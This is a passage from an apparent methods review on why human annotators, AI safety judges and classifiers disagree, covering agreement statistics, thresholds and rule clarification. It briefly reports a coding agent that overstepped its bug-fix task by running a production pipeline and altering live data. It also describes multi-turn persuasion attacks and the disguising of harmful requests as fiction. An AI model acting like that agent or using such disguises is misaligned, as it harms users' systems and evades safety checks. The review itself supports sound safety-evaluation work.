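*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) provides a set of chatbot replies whose categories existed before anyone judged them. Native speakers translated its 500 prompts, which fall into nine categories, into 12 South Asian languages. Ten chatbots answered the prompts, GPT-4o labelled all 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000.

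Kappa between the people and the judge was 0.71 on harmful instructions, 0.68 on harmless control prompts and 0.56 on prompts written to be tricky or ambiguous. The threshold model predicts this dip in agreement on tricky prompts, but the dip depends on the choice of measure. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also calculated a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements much more heavily. It was 0.61 on the tricky prompts and 0.63 on the harmless ones, so the difference nearly disappeared. Disagreements about replies to harmless prompts were apparently often large, such as "safe" against "unsafe".

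Replies that neither help nor plainly refuse seem especially hard to label consistently. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one small judge model labelled about 2.5 million replies three times, with a differently worded prompt each time. The three verdicts matched on 75% of all replies but on only 48% of those in the "safe redirection" category. The judge saw the replies without the requests, which makes it hard to tell whether a reply redirects the user.

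Few studies have people, an AI judge and a safety classifier label the same cases. Nakamura and colleagues and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used no safety classifier, and Muhumuza and colleagues used no AI judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *MUSE*, but on only 140 replies. They sent harmful requests to six chatbots, some directly and some through attempts at persuasion lasting up to ten turns. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each reply complied fully, complied partly, refused indirectly, refused directly or gave no usable answer. The safety classifier WildGuard labelled samples of the replies as harmful or not.

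| Signals compared | Replies | What counts as unsafe | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and judge | 1,175 single-turn | Full compliance | 98.3% | 0.65 |
| Classifier and judge | 1,175 single-turn | Full or partial compliance | 97.3% | 0.56 |
| Classifier and judge | 290 multi-turn | Full compliance | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| Classifier and judge | 290 multi-turn | Full or partial compliance | 77.9% | 0.53 |
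| Classifier and people | 140 multi-turn | Full or partial compliance | 72.9% | 0.44 |

The fall in agreement from 98.3% to 62.1% may not be due to longer conversations, because the two samples are very different. The chatbots complied fully with only about 3% of direct requests, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on roughly 97% of the single-turn replies. The judge found full compliance in 35% of the multi-turn sample.

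Much of the disagreement on multi-turn replies comes from the classifier and the judge having different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The classifier flagged 59% of these replies and the judge flagged 35%, so they had to disagree on at least 24%. They actually disagreed on 38%. When partial compliance also counts as unsafe, the judge's share rises to 69%, the minimum disagreement falls to 10%, and the actual disagreement falls to 22%. The disagreement beyond the minimum hardly changes, going from 14% to 12%.

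With partial compliance counted as unsafe, kappa is also nearly the same for single-turn and multi-turn replies. Conversation length is unlikely to have affected agreement directly, because both signals were based on only the underlying request and a single reply. Wang and colleagues found that the disputed replies were mostly partial compliance in the form of fiction or role-play. Such replies are borderline because they give the user something usable but not everything they asked for.

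People found the same distinction difficult. On 50 replies that two people labelled, their kappa was 0.56 on whether the chatbot had complied fully and 0.69 on whether it had complied at all. In the larger sample of 140, the human labels matched 11 of the judge's 12 verdicts of direct refusal but only 29 of its 50 verdicts of full compliance. The sample deliberately contains many compliant replies, so these figures apply to the difficult part of the traffic, not all of it.

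In another comparison of a classifier with a judge, most of the disagreement was over replies the classifier had flagged. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 62 of 400 replies to harmful requests, and a judge based on DeepSeek called 26 of those safe. The judge flagged 13 of the 338 replies that Llama Guard passed. Without a separate measure of severity, these counts don't show whether the 26 replies were borderline or Llama Guard had made mistakes.

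### Why better models can produce more borderline cases

The share of borderline cases can change as AI systems improve. Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026) saw this in COMPOSITE-STEM, a benchmark of 70 science tasks written by experts. For about half the tasks, a panel of five AI judges voted on whether an answer met each of the experts' criteria. The judges were unanimous on 127 of 195 criteria (65%) for the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 166 of 190 (87%) for the two weaker ones, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

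When the judges agreed about the weaker models, they usually agreed that the answer had failed. All five judges rejected the weaker models' answers on 147 of 190 criteria, compared with 84 of 195 for the stronger models. Excluding those unanimous failures, the judges split on 68 of the remaining 111 criteria (61%) for the stronger models and 24 of the remaining 43 (56%) for the weaker ones. Answers with some merit were about equally hard to grade in both groups, but the stronger models produced them more often.

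This effect may not last. The best model solved only 21% of the tasks, and a model that solved nearly all of them would presumably get mostly unanimous passes. A similar effect could appear in safety if chatbots that used to refuse outright learn to give careful partial help, the kind of reply on which the signals in *MUSE* disagreed. The evidence for this is indirect, because Waters and colleagues tested science tasks and had no human graders. Still, a team that measured its borderline share on an older model should measure it again on a new one.

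### Disagreement on cases that look clear

Signals can also disagree on clear cases, as the bots on Reddit show. A team that selects cases by disagreement will therefore collect both borderline cases and clear cases that some signals got wrong, and the two need different treatment.

Some disagreements arise because the labels describe different things. The two people and the AI judge in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed with one another on 93% to 95% of exchanges. The labels that came with the prompts matched the two people's labels on only 61% and 57%. Most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe replies, where the prompt's label correctly described the request and the people's labels correctly described the exchange. AI annotators can also mix up what they are labelling. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with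 Interpretability* (2026) gives examples in which they disagreed about a safe reply to an unsafe prompt, although their task was to label the reply.

Broad categories cause disagreement too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 73% of their questions about regulated advice and automated decisions safe but most of the replies unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges did not apply the category so widely. Under Haiku's reading, even a sensible, harmless answer to an ordinary question about savings would be unsafe, so the judges would disagree about it.

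Safety classifiers also differ in which harms they cover. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on examples that broke or respected specific rules from more than 150 policy documents. On violations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, WildGuard caught 90% and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%, so they disagreed on at least 86% of the violations. On cybersecurity violations, WildGuard caught 86% and Llama Guard 4 caught 76%. A gap as large as the GDPR one is unlikely to come from borderline examples alone. Much of that category is probably outside Llama Guard 4's scope.

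Surface wording misleads classifiers much as it misleads keyword filters. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, reports false alarms on harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. It also reports that many of the classifier's apparent errors came from doubtful reference labels, so a classifier that disagrees with a benchmark is not always wrong.

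Disguise does the opposite by making harmful requests look innocent. The question about the date's drink is still a clear case when the user presents it as a scene in a film script, but a signal that accepts the framing will label it safe. In *Paved with True Intents*, people reviewed prompts labelled safe in a public data set and relabelled 18.7% of the adversarial ones as harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones, though the sample held only prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong. Kang and colleagues found that classifiers withstood adversarial rewriting better when the risk was severe, which suggests that clear harm is harder to disguise.

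An unfamiliar language can have a similar effect. In *IndicSafe*, kappa between the people and the judge ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, a gap almost as wide as the one between the tricky prompts and the harmful instructions. The prompts were translations of the same 500 questions, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. But the chatbots' replies varied by language, and some may have been harder to judge because they were poorly written.

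The evidence on long conversations is mixed. The judge in *MUSE* read one reply at a time, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can miss harm that appears only when several replies are read together. A person who read the whole conversation could find such a case clear and still disagree with the judge. Kang and colleagues found classifiers more reliable on conversations than on single requests, perhaps because a conversation gives more evidence of what the user wants. Before treating a long conversation as borderline, a team should check that the annotators, judges and classifiers were all given the same turns.

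## Finding out why the signals disagree on a case

Suppose an AI judge and an annotator disagree on the question about the father's sleeping tablet. One of them may have been careless or seen less of the conversation, or they may have different thresholds. The rule may be unclear, the judge may be bad at the task, or their answers may reflect values on which people differ. Another label would help with only some of these problems. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out that the usual response, a majority vote, treats mistakes, unclear policies and differences of value as the same thing.

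A team can test a sample of disputed cases for all six causes. It should test for instability first, because the reasons behind a single verdict mean little if the next run would reverse it.

### Unstable verdicts

The test is to give the same signal the same case again. An AI judge can run twice on an identical prompt, while annotators need a gap of some days so that they don't remember their answer. Suppose one judge calls a case unsafe in a share p₁ of its runs and another does so in a share p₂. If the runs are independent, then

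disagreement rate = average self-disagreement + (p₁ − p₂)²

where a judge's self-disagreement is how often two of its own runs differ. Only the squared term needs another explanation. If the shares are 90% and 50%, the judges disagree half the time. Instability accounts for 34 percentage points of that and a real difference between the judges for 16.

Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. For the four smaller judges, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of runs gave different verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 12% of records and with Gemini 3 Flash on 37%. Instability between runs explains at most about 4 percentage points of either figure. This instability can be far worse elsewhere. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges' scores for generated text varied so much between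 runs that the worst were almost arbitrary.

A judge can also give the same verdict every time and still depend on incidental wording in the policy. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy in five ways. Three of the rewordings changed only the sentence structure, the vocabulary or the position of exceptions, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. These three still changed up to 10.4% of verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary instability, with the highest figure coming from Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. For the other three smaller judges, moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front was the most disruptive of these rewordings, and it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewording than when the original policy was repeated.

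There is only weak evidence that unstable verdicts mark borderline cases. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear records under rewordings that kept the meaning. Half the records were clear and three of the five rewordings kept the meaning, so about 30% of the changes would have fallen in this group if they had been spread evenly across records and rewordings. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at 18%, was well below that. For the other judges, whether a verdict changes with the wording is little help in identifying borderline cases.

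### Different thresholds

If one signal is stricter than another, most of their disagreements will go the same way. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates strictness from skill. It needs two numbers for each signal: the hit rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the signal flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The two measures, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are

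d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, so z(0.9) is 1.28. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average harmful case and the average harmless case on the signal's scale, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. A signal with a positive c flags fewer cases than it would with its threshold at the midpoint.

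| | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Signal B | 70% | 6% | 2.08 | 0.52 |

Signal A catches more harm than signal B because it is stricter, not because it is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. If the two signals score every case the same way, their disagreement comes entirely from their thresholds, and moving one threshold removes it without any new labels.

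Two signals with equal d′ can make mistakes on different cases, so matching their thresholds may not remove the disagreement. Suppose 5% of cases are harmful and the team moves A's threshold to match B's. If the signals score cases identically, disagreement falls from 14% to almost nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 16% to 6%. If their errors are independent, it falls from 24% to 13%, partly because A now flags fewer cases overall. Thresholds therefore explain most of the disagreement when the signals score cases alike, and about half when their errors are independent.

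To find out which situation it is in, a team can take the scores it already has, move one threshold until the flag rates match, and count the disagreements that remain. It can also check which signal flagged the case in each of the original disagreements. That would always be A if only the thresholds differed, but it would be B about a fifth of the time if the errors were independent.

AI judges differ in strictness. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 coding-agent records from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and the Claude models low. But two of the paper's examples show disagreements that a new threshold could not fix. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and altered live data (reference score 8). In the other, an agent saved a website token that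 was public by design (reference score 2). GPT-5.5 gave both a 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2, so no threshold would let either model flag the pipeline run and pass the token. Claude Opus 4.8 scored them 5 and 3, which is too lenient on the pipeline run but in the right order.

Instructions can move a model's threshold for flagging (c) without improving its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (d′). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* gave 13 chatbots the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and counted a refusal as a flag. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the equivalent variation in d′. As prompts went from vague to explicit with a default for uncertain cases, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while average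 d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with those averages would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 6% of safe requests instead of 5%.

The study measured chatbots' refusals, not judges' verdicts, and tested its three strongest models on only 28 to 30 requests each. It still gives teams a reason to check the false-alarm rate when a new prompt helps a judge catch more harm, before they conclude that the judge has improved.

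### Missing context

Signals that are given different parts of an exchange can disagree even if they would apply the rule identically. Showing both signals the full exchange and comparing their verdicts again tests for this problem and also fixes it. For example, an earlier message might show that the father's doctor has approved hiding the tablet in food. If the signals agree once both have that message, the disagreement came from missing context, and the rule doesn't need to change. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes the same distinction between ambiguity, where context is missing, and vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

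Sometimes the missing context is general knowledge. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 prompts whose safety depended on slang or events from after July 2025, which were not in the training data of most of their 13 judges. Giving the judges a short explanation raised their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 0.06. Cohere's Command A gained 0.19, while Qwen3's score fell slightly. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on prompts that drew on local knowledge in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms.

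Extra text can change verdicts even when it is irrelevant. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. A fair test of added text therefore needs a control. As a control, Alloula and colleagues gave their judges explanations that belonged to other prompts, and these changed fewer verdicts than the right explanations did.

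Annotators should also not see context that the deployed signal will never have. If annotators read the doctor's approval but the classifier gets only the last message, the classifier will receive different labels for the same input.

### An unclear rule

You can test the rule by asking which clause was applied to produce each signal. For the father's question, one annotator might answer that the father has not consented, and another that a son with legal authority can consent for him. Both applied the same clause but understood "consent" differently. If they name different clauses, the rule probably doesn't specify which takes priority. If they can't name one, the rule may not cover the case.

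The last answer may be common. In Wang, Díaz and colleagues' *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm and could explain their ratings in comments. They often gave reasons outside the task's categories of bias, violence and sexual content, such as frightening distortions in a face. The comments don't show how widespread these reasons were, because people commented on only about 17% of the images they rated and a third of the raters never commented.

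Stated reasons can also be wrong, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and an AI judge's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* instead infers each annotator's rule from the labels. It marks which of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", appear in a text. A simple model, called an annotator policy model, then learns which concepts lead a particular annotator to answer "unsafe", and the differences between two such models suggest where the annotators' rules differ. As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another, and the policy models recovered the difference.

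The method is less convincing on individual disputes. When five AI annotators labelled replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, pairs of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. One version of the policy models matched the AI annotators they imitated on only 73% to 82% of replies, so the models' errors were about as common as the disagreements they were meant to explain. The models are better at suggesting patterns for a person to check.

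On 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, each rated by 123 people, the policy models suggested why some raters were stricter than the experts. Some had judged the whole exchange instead of only the chatbot's reply, a mistake that better instructions or training could fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Their objections revealed a gap in the policy, which didn't say whether either response was acceptable.

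For an AI judge, a more direct test is to edit the disputed clause and see whether the verdict changes to match. Alloula and colleagues tried two edited policies. One defined any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other defined any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for support services. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%. Removing the original policy hardly affected their accuracy. They seem to have relied mainly on a boundary between safe and unsafe that they learned in training, which happened to match the original policy.

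When Alloula and colleagues had the judges use the same definitions to sort prompts into classes "A" and "B", with no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had when judging safety. They had understood the edited definitions better than their safety verdicts suggested.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed far more of their verdicts when a strict policy became lenient. Half of Weng's records were ambiguous by design, and the lenient policy only asked the judges to tolerate more risk within the same categories. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to contradict their training, for example by calling a dangerous self-harm request safe. A judge may follow one kind of edit and ignore another, so the test has to edit the disputed clause itself. If the verdicts don't change, rewriting that clause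 may help the annotators but won't make the judge agree with them.

### A weak judge or a hard task

A judge's agreement with people means little unless you also know how well people agree with one another on the same cases. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa with the human annotators was close to the annotators' kappa with one another, so the judge had little room to improve. If the annotators had agreed almost perfectly, a judge with the same kappa would probably have caused most of the disagreements.

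The study of system prompts did not measure agreement between people. One person checked 105 of the judge's labels and agreed with 72 of them, for a kappa of 0.56. Most of the mismatches involved replies that offered safe help in place of what the user wanted. A second person might have disagreed with the first about the same replies, so the check can't show whether the judge is weak or the category is hard to label. The judge's labels agreed more closely across three versions of its prompt, with a kappa of 0.75, but the judge could have repeated the same errors under all three.

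Agreement among AI judges can't replace the human comparison either. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 5's and Claude Opus 4.8's rankings of the coding records had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, while no model's ranking had a correlation above 0.90 with the reference labels, which AI models had also produced. Averaging several runs of one judge barely improved its scores in most cases, because averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones.

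It also helps to check the AI judge on cases where people agree. A weak judge will get many of those wrong too, while a competent judge facing a hard task will disagree with people mostly on cases where people disagree with each other.

### Differences in values

People who understand the rule and have the same context may still disagree about what counts as harm. If they disagree because their values differ, raters grouped by background, such as education, should differ more than raters grouped at random. In DICES, college-educated raters were more likely than those with less education to object when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which they may have seen as medical advice.

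This test needs many raters per case. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another call a reply unsafe. With 60 raters in each group, the gap is about three and a half times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a real difference. With six in each, it is barely larger than the standard error. The usual three labels per case are therefore too few to show a group difference on a single case, but a team can pool labels from many cases of the same kind. Testing many cases also produces false positives. In 350 conversations with no real group differences, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would still flag about 17.

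The wording of the question can create or hide group differences. Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked people how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. The ratings for others were higher, and how much higher varied between demographic groups. Two groups might therefore disagree because one was thinking of itself and the other of the public. The team should settle whose harm the rule is about before it attributes the disagreement to different values.

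Even then, values and unclear rules are hard to separate completely as causes of disagreement. Deciding whether a son can consent for his father requires a moral choice, and raters who disagree with that choice may keep disagreeing after the rule is clear.

### Cases with more than one correct label

For some cases, a single person may find both answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most labelling tasks hide it by making raters choose one answer.

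Suppose 100 annotators have to call the father's question safe or unsafe, and they split evenly. Half may be sure it is safe and half sure it is unsafe, or all 100 may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. You can't tell which from the votes. If the annotators could tick every answer they found reasonable, "unsafe" would get 50 ticks in the first situation and 100 in the second.

Forced choices can also create disagreement. An annotator and a judge may each find both answers reasonable, but the annotator picks "safe" when in doubt and the judge picks "unsafe". They would disagree on every such case despite having the same view of it. Guerdan and colleagues show that AI judges differ widely in how they choose when both answers seem reasonable. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability that a judge who chose the negative label would also accept the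 positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by Guerdan and colleagues' method, which uses every answer a rater finds reasonable. The size of that gap is uncertain because the existing data sets held only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and tried a range of values.

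A team can ask its annotators for one answer and then for every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments, collecting both kinds of answer on about 100 cases was enough to recover most of the benefit. If many annotators accept more than one answer, that suggests the case is indeterminate. Disagreement among annotators who each accept only one answer suggests another cause, such as a difference in values.

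Several causes can affect the same case, so it is worth measuring disagreement again after each remedy.

| Cause | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unstable verdicts | The same signal changes its verdict on a repeat | Retrain or replace careless annotators; combine repeated verdicts |
| Different thresholds | One signal is nearly always stricter, and matching flag rates removes most disputes | Move a threshold according to the cost of each kind of error |
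| Missing context | Verdicts converge when both signals see the whole exchange, but not when they see irrelevant text | Give every signal the same context |
| Unclear rule | Signals name different clauses, read one clause differently or can't name one | Rewrite the rule, then check that the AI judge follows the change |
| Weak judge | The judge agrees with people much less than they agree with one another | Replace the judge, or train it on more human labels |
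| Differences in values | Groups of raters differ by more than random groups would, even with a clear rule | Decide openly whose view the rule should follow, and keep a record of the split |
| More than one correct label | Annotators tick both answers as reasonable | Allow both answers, or state which one to give when in doubt |

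## Clarifying the written rule before buying more labels

If annotators disagree about the father's sleeping tablet because the rule doesn't define consent, more labels will only measure the split more precisely. Suppose 60% of annotators would call the question unsafe. Two panels of three would reach opposite majority verdicts 46% of the time, and two panels of 11 would do so 37% of the time. Adding a sentence to the rule on who can consent for a person with dementia could settle this question and every other one that depends on the same point.

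### The refinement loop

AI judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of cases and rerun after every change to the rule, so a team can use them to find where such sentences are missing. The loop below combines procedures recommended by Berlin and Swanda and by Nakamura and colleagues.

1. Label a small random sample by hand under the draft rule, and fix the gaps that this reveals.
2. Run AI judges from several developers on real cases. Each judge returns a verdict and the clause it applied.
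3. Collect the cases on which the judges split.
4. Trace each split to a clause, a conflict between clauses or a missing clause.
5. Write a ruling, which is a specific edit to the rule. The person responsible for the rule accepts, changes or rejects it.
6. Run the judges on the same cases again, under both the old rule and the new one.
7. Repeat until new rulings stop removing splits, then test the final rule on cases that played no part in writing it.

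The judges should come from different developers so that they are less likely to share errors. Nakamura and colleagues also advise dropping weak judges, whose disagreements may be unrelated to the rule.

For the father's question, a ruling could be: "Someone with legal authority over a patient's medical care can consent for the patient. If the user does not mention having this authority, label the request unsafe." The second sentence is necessary because few users will mention their legal status. Without it, the judges could apply the same principle and still disagree if one assumes the son has authority and the other doesn't.

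The clauses that judges cite can help show which parts of the rule need clarifying. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had AI models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When two of the models disagreed, they cited substantially different parts of the policy. A new ruling can create problems elsewhere in the document, so Berlin and Swanda have an AI model check each edit against the rest of the document and against the rules for other harms. Most of the edits their AI tools suggested were useful, but a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections.

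Step 6 includes the old rule because some splits disappear on a second run even if the rule hasn't changed. If two judges each call a case unsafe in half of their runs, they will agree on it half the time, so about half of such cases would look fixed on a second run. Only improvement beyond what the old rule shows when rerun can be credited to the ruling.

A cheaper version of the loop uses only one judge. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then ran one AI labelling system under both wordings. People reviewed only the cases where the two sets of labels differed, then revised the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets matched with an F1 score above 0.9. This method finds phrases whose wording affects the labels, but it misses any clause that the system misreads the same way under both wordings.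 The paper defines a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply alike, which is a harder test than getting matching labels from one system.

### A revised codebook for political texts

Nakamura and colleagues tested a clearer rule on one of their 14 questions, which was whether a record of US deliberations in a Cold War crisis dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. The three researchers' alpha with one another was about 0.27 at first. When they relabelled the same texts using a more detailed codebook that one of them had written, it rose to 0.64. Several of the 13 language models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before.

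Some of the researchers' improvement may have come from practice, because they had seen the texts before. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test, since each saw only one codebook, assigned at random. The revised codebook made them more consistent. On 20 texts, alpha was 0.05 among the 10 workers who used the original codebook and 0.36 among the 12 who used the revised one, and average Gini impurity fell from 0.42 to 0.29. The workers' agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which could easily be chance in an experiment this small (p = 0.17).

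Under the revised codebook, the researchers disagreed with the labels from the original political-science study about as often as they did with one another, which suggests that they had not simply settled on a private interpretation.

The paper attributes the improvement to clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and guidance for mixed cases. But the two codebooks it prints have almost the same definitions and rules. The main visible difference is four worked examples, two for each answer. If the examples caused most of the improvement, a team could try the same fix in an afternoon.

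### Replacing a paragraph with 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, made a much larger change by replacing the one-paragraph definition of each type of harm with a document they call a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes exclusions, boundaries with other harms, worked examples and rulings on past disputes. Judges give separate verdicts on whether the user intended harm and whether harmful content appeared in the conversation.

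The table shows how often some of the judges disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 real conversations, after weighting for how rare harm is.

| Judge | Verdict | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment, intent | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Non-violent crime, intent | 7.2 | 2.8 |
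| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The first row is the 57-fold reduction that the paper highlights. It is the largest of 30 comparisons, and the median reduction is about 5.5-fold. It also depends on very few conversations. Each split on a sampled negative adds about 1 to the weighted rate, so a rate of 0.4 means the judges split on no negatives and about nine suspected positives. One split on a negative would have cut the reduction to about 16-fold. The improvement was still large, because the same two judges must have split on at least 14 negatives under the paragraph definition.

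Berlin and Swanda credit the constitution's exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI, for the drop in disagreement. The harassment constitution also instructs judges to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. In the threshold model, both changes raise every judge's threshold to a severity that few conversations reach. Disagreement then falls because fewer conversations are near that threshold, even if no judge reads them more accurately. The team may want the stricter standard, but it should compare flag rates before and after the change to see how much of the new agreement comes from flagging less.

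Long rules are harder for people to apply. Berlin and Swanda had human annotators and AI judges use the same constitutions to label 392 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For non-violent crime, three annotators disagreed on 301 requests per 1,000, while three AI judges disagreed on 84. The gaps were much smaller for harassment (43 for annotators, 38 for judges) and hate speech (23 and 14).

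The large gap may come mostly from one line about piracy. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and the paper reports 100 similar cases. A rate of 301 per 1,000 is 118 of the 392 requests. If the annotator who flagged piracy was one of the three in the comparison, piracy could account for most of those 118, and a short reminder might have removed most of the gap. Many people don't think of piracy as a real crime, so this fits Berlin and Swanda's explanation that annotators fall back on intuition because nobody can keep hundreds of lines in mind while labelling.

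Some small models also struggle with long rules. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, typically because Nano matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to read policies, mostly performed about as well as the large models, so size is not the only factor. A team that plans to deploy a small judge should include that judge when it runs the loop. The team could also have a large judge apply the long rule and train a small classifier on the resulting labels.

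### Looking for faults in OpenAI's specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement to look for faults in an existing rule. AI models wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement.

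Three AI evaluators then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. An answer failed if most evaluators called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all break the specification, the specification is probably at fault. For example, if a request has both a legitimate research use and a potential for harm, answering it could break a safety principle and refusing could break the principle of assuming the best intentions.

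Scenarios with high disagreement produced more failures of every kind. In a random sample, at least one of the five models failed in 23.9% of scenarios and all five failed in 1.1%. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. Among scenarios with any failure, the share in which all five failed rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. Much of the rise in joint failures could therefore come from harder requests rather than from contradictions in the specification. The paper's examples show that contradictions exist, but not how common they are. The study also did not test a rewritten specification. Someone still had to read the scenarios, though disagreement was a good guide to which ones were worth reading.

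The evaluators also disagreed, with a kappa of 0.42. All five models failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, but that share would have been 49.4% if one evaluator's objection had been enough to fail an answer. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out established theories was inaccurate. A ruling on whether an omission can be inaccurate would settle that case and others like it.

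### How agreement can rise under a worse rule

A rule can produce almost perfect agreement and still be bad. If the sleeping-tablet rule banned every request that mentions both a medicine and a food, any two judges would apply it the same way and flag the harmless yoghurt question. Chakrabarti and colleagues needed clear policies to train a model that follows instructions, and they write that it didn't matter whether the policies were wise.

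*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a program rewrote rules to maximise agreement. The researchers took rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and had one AI judge apply each rule under 12 interpretive strategies based on legal principles, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules on which the 12 readings differed most. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly.

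| Original rule for a reply | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Must respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Must not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Must minimise overall threats to humanity | Must prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

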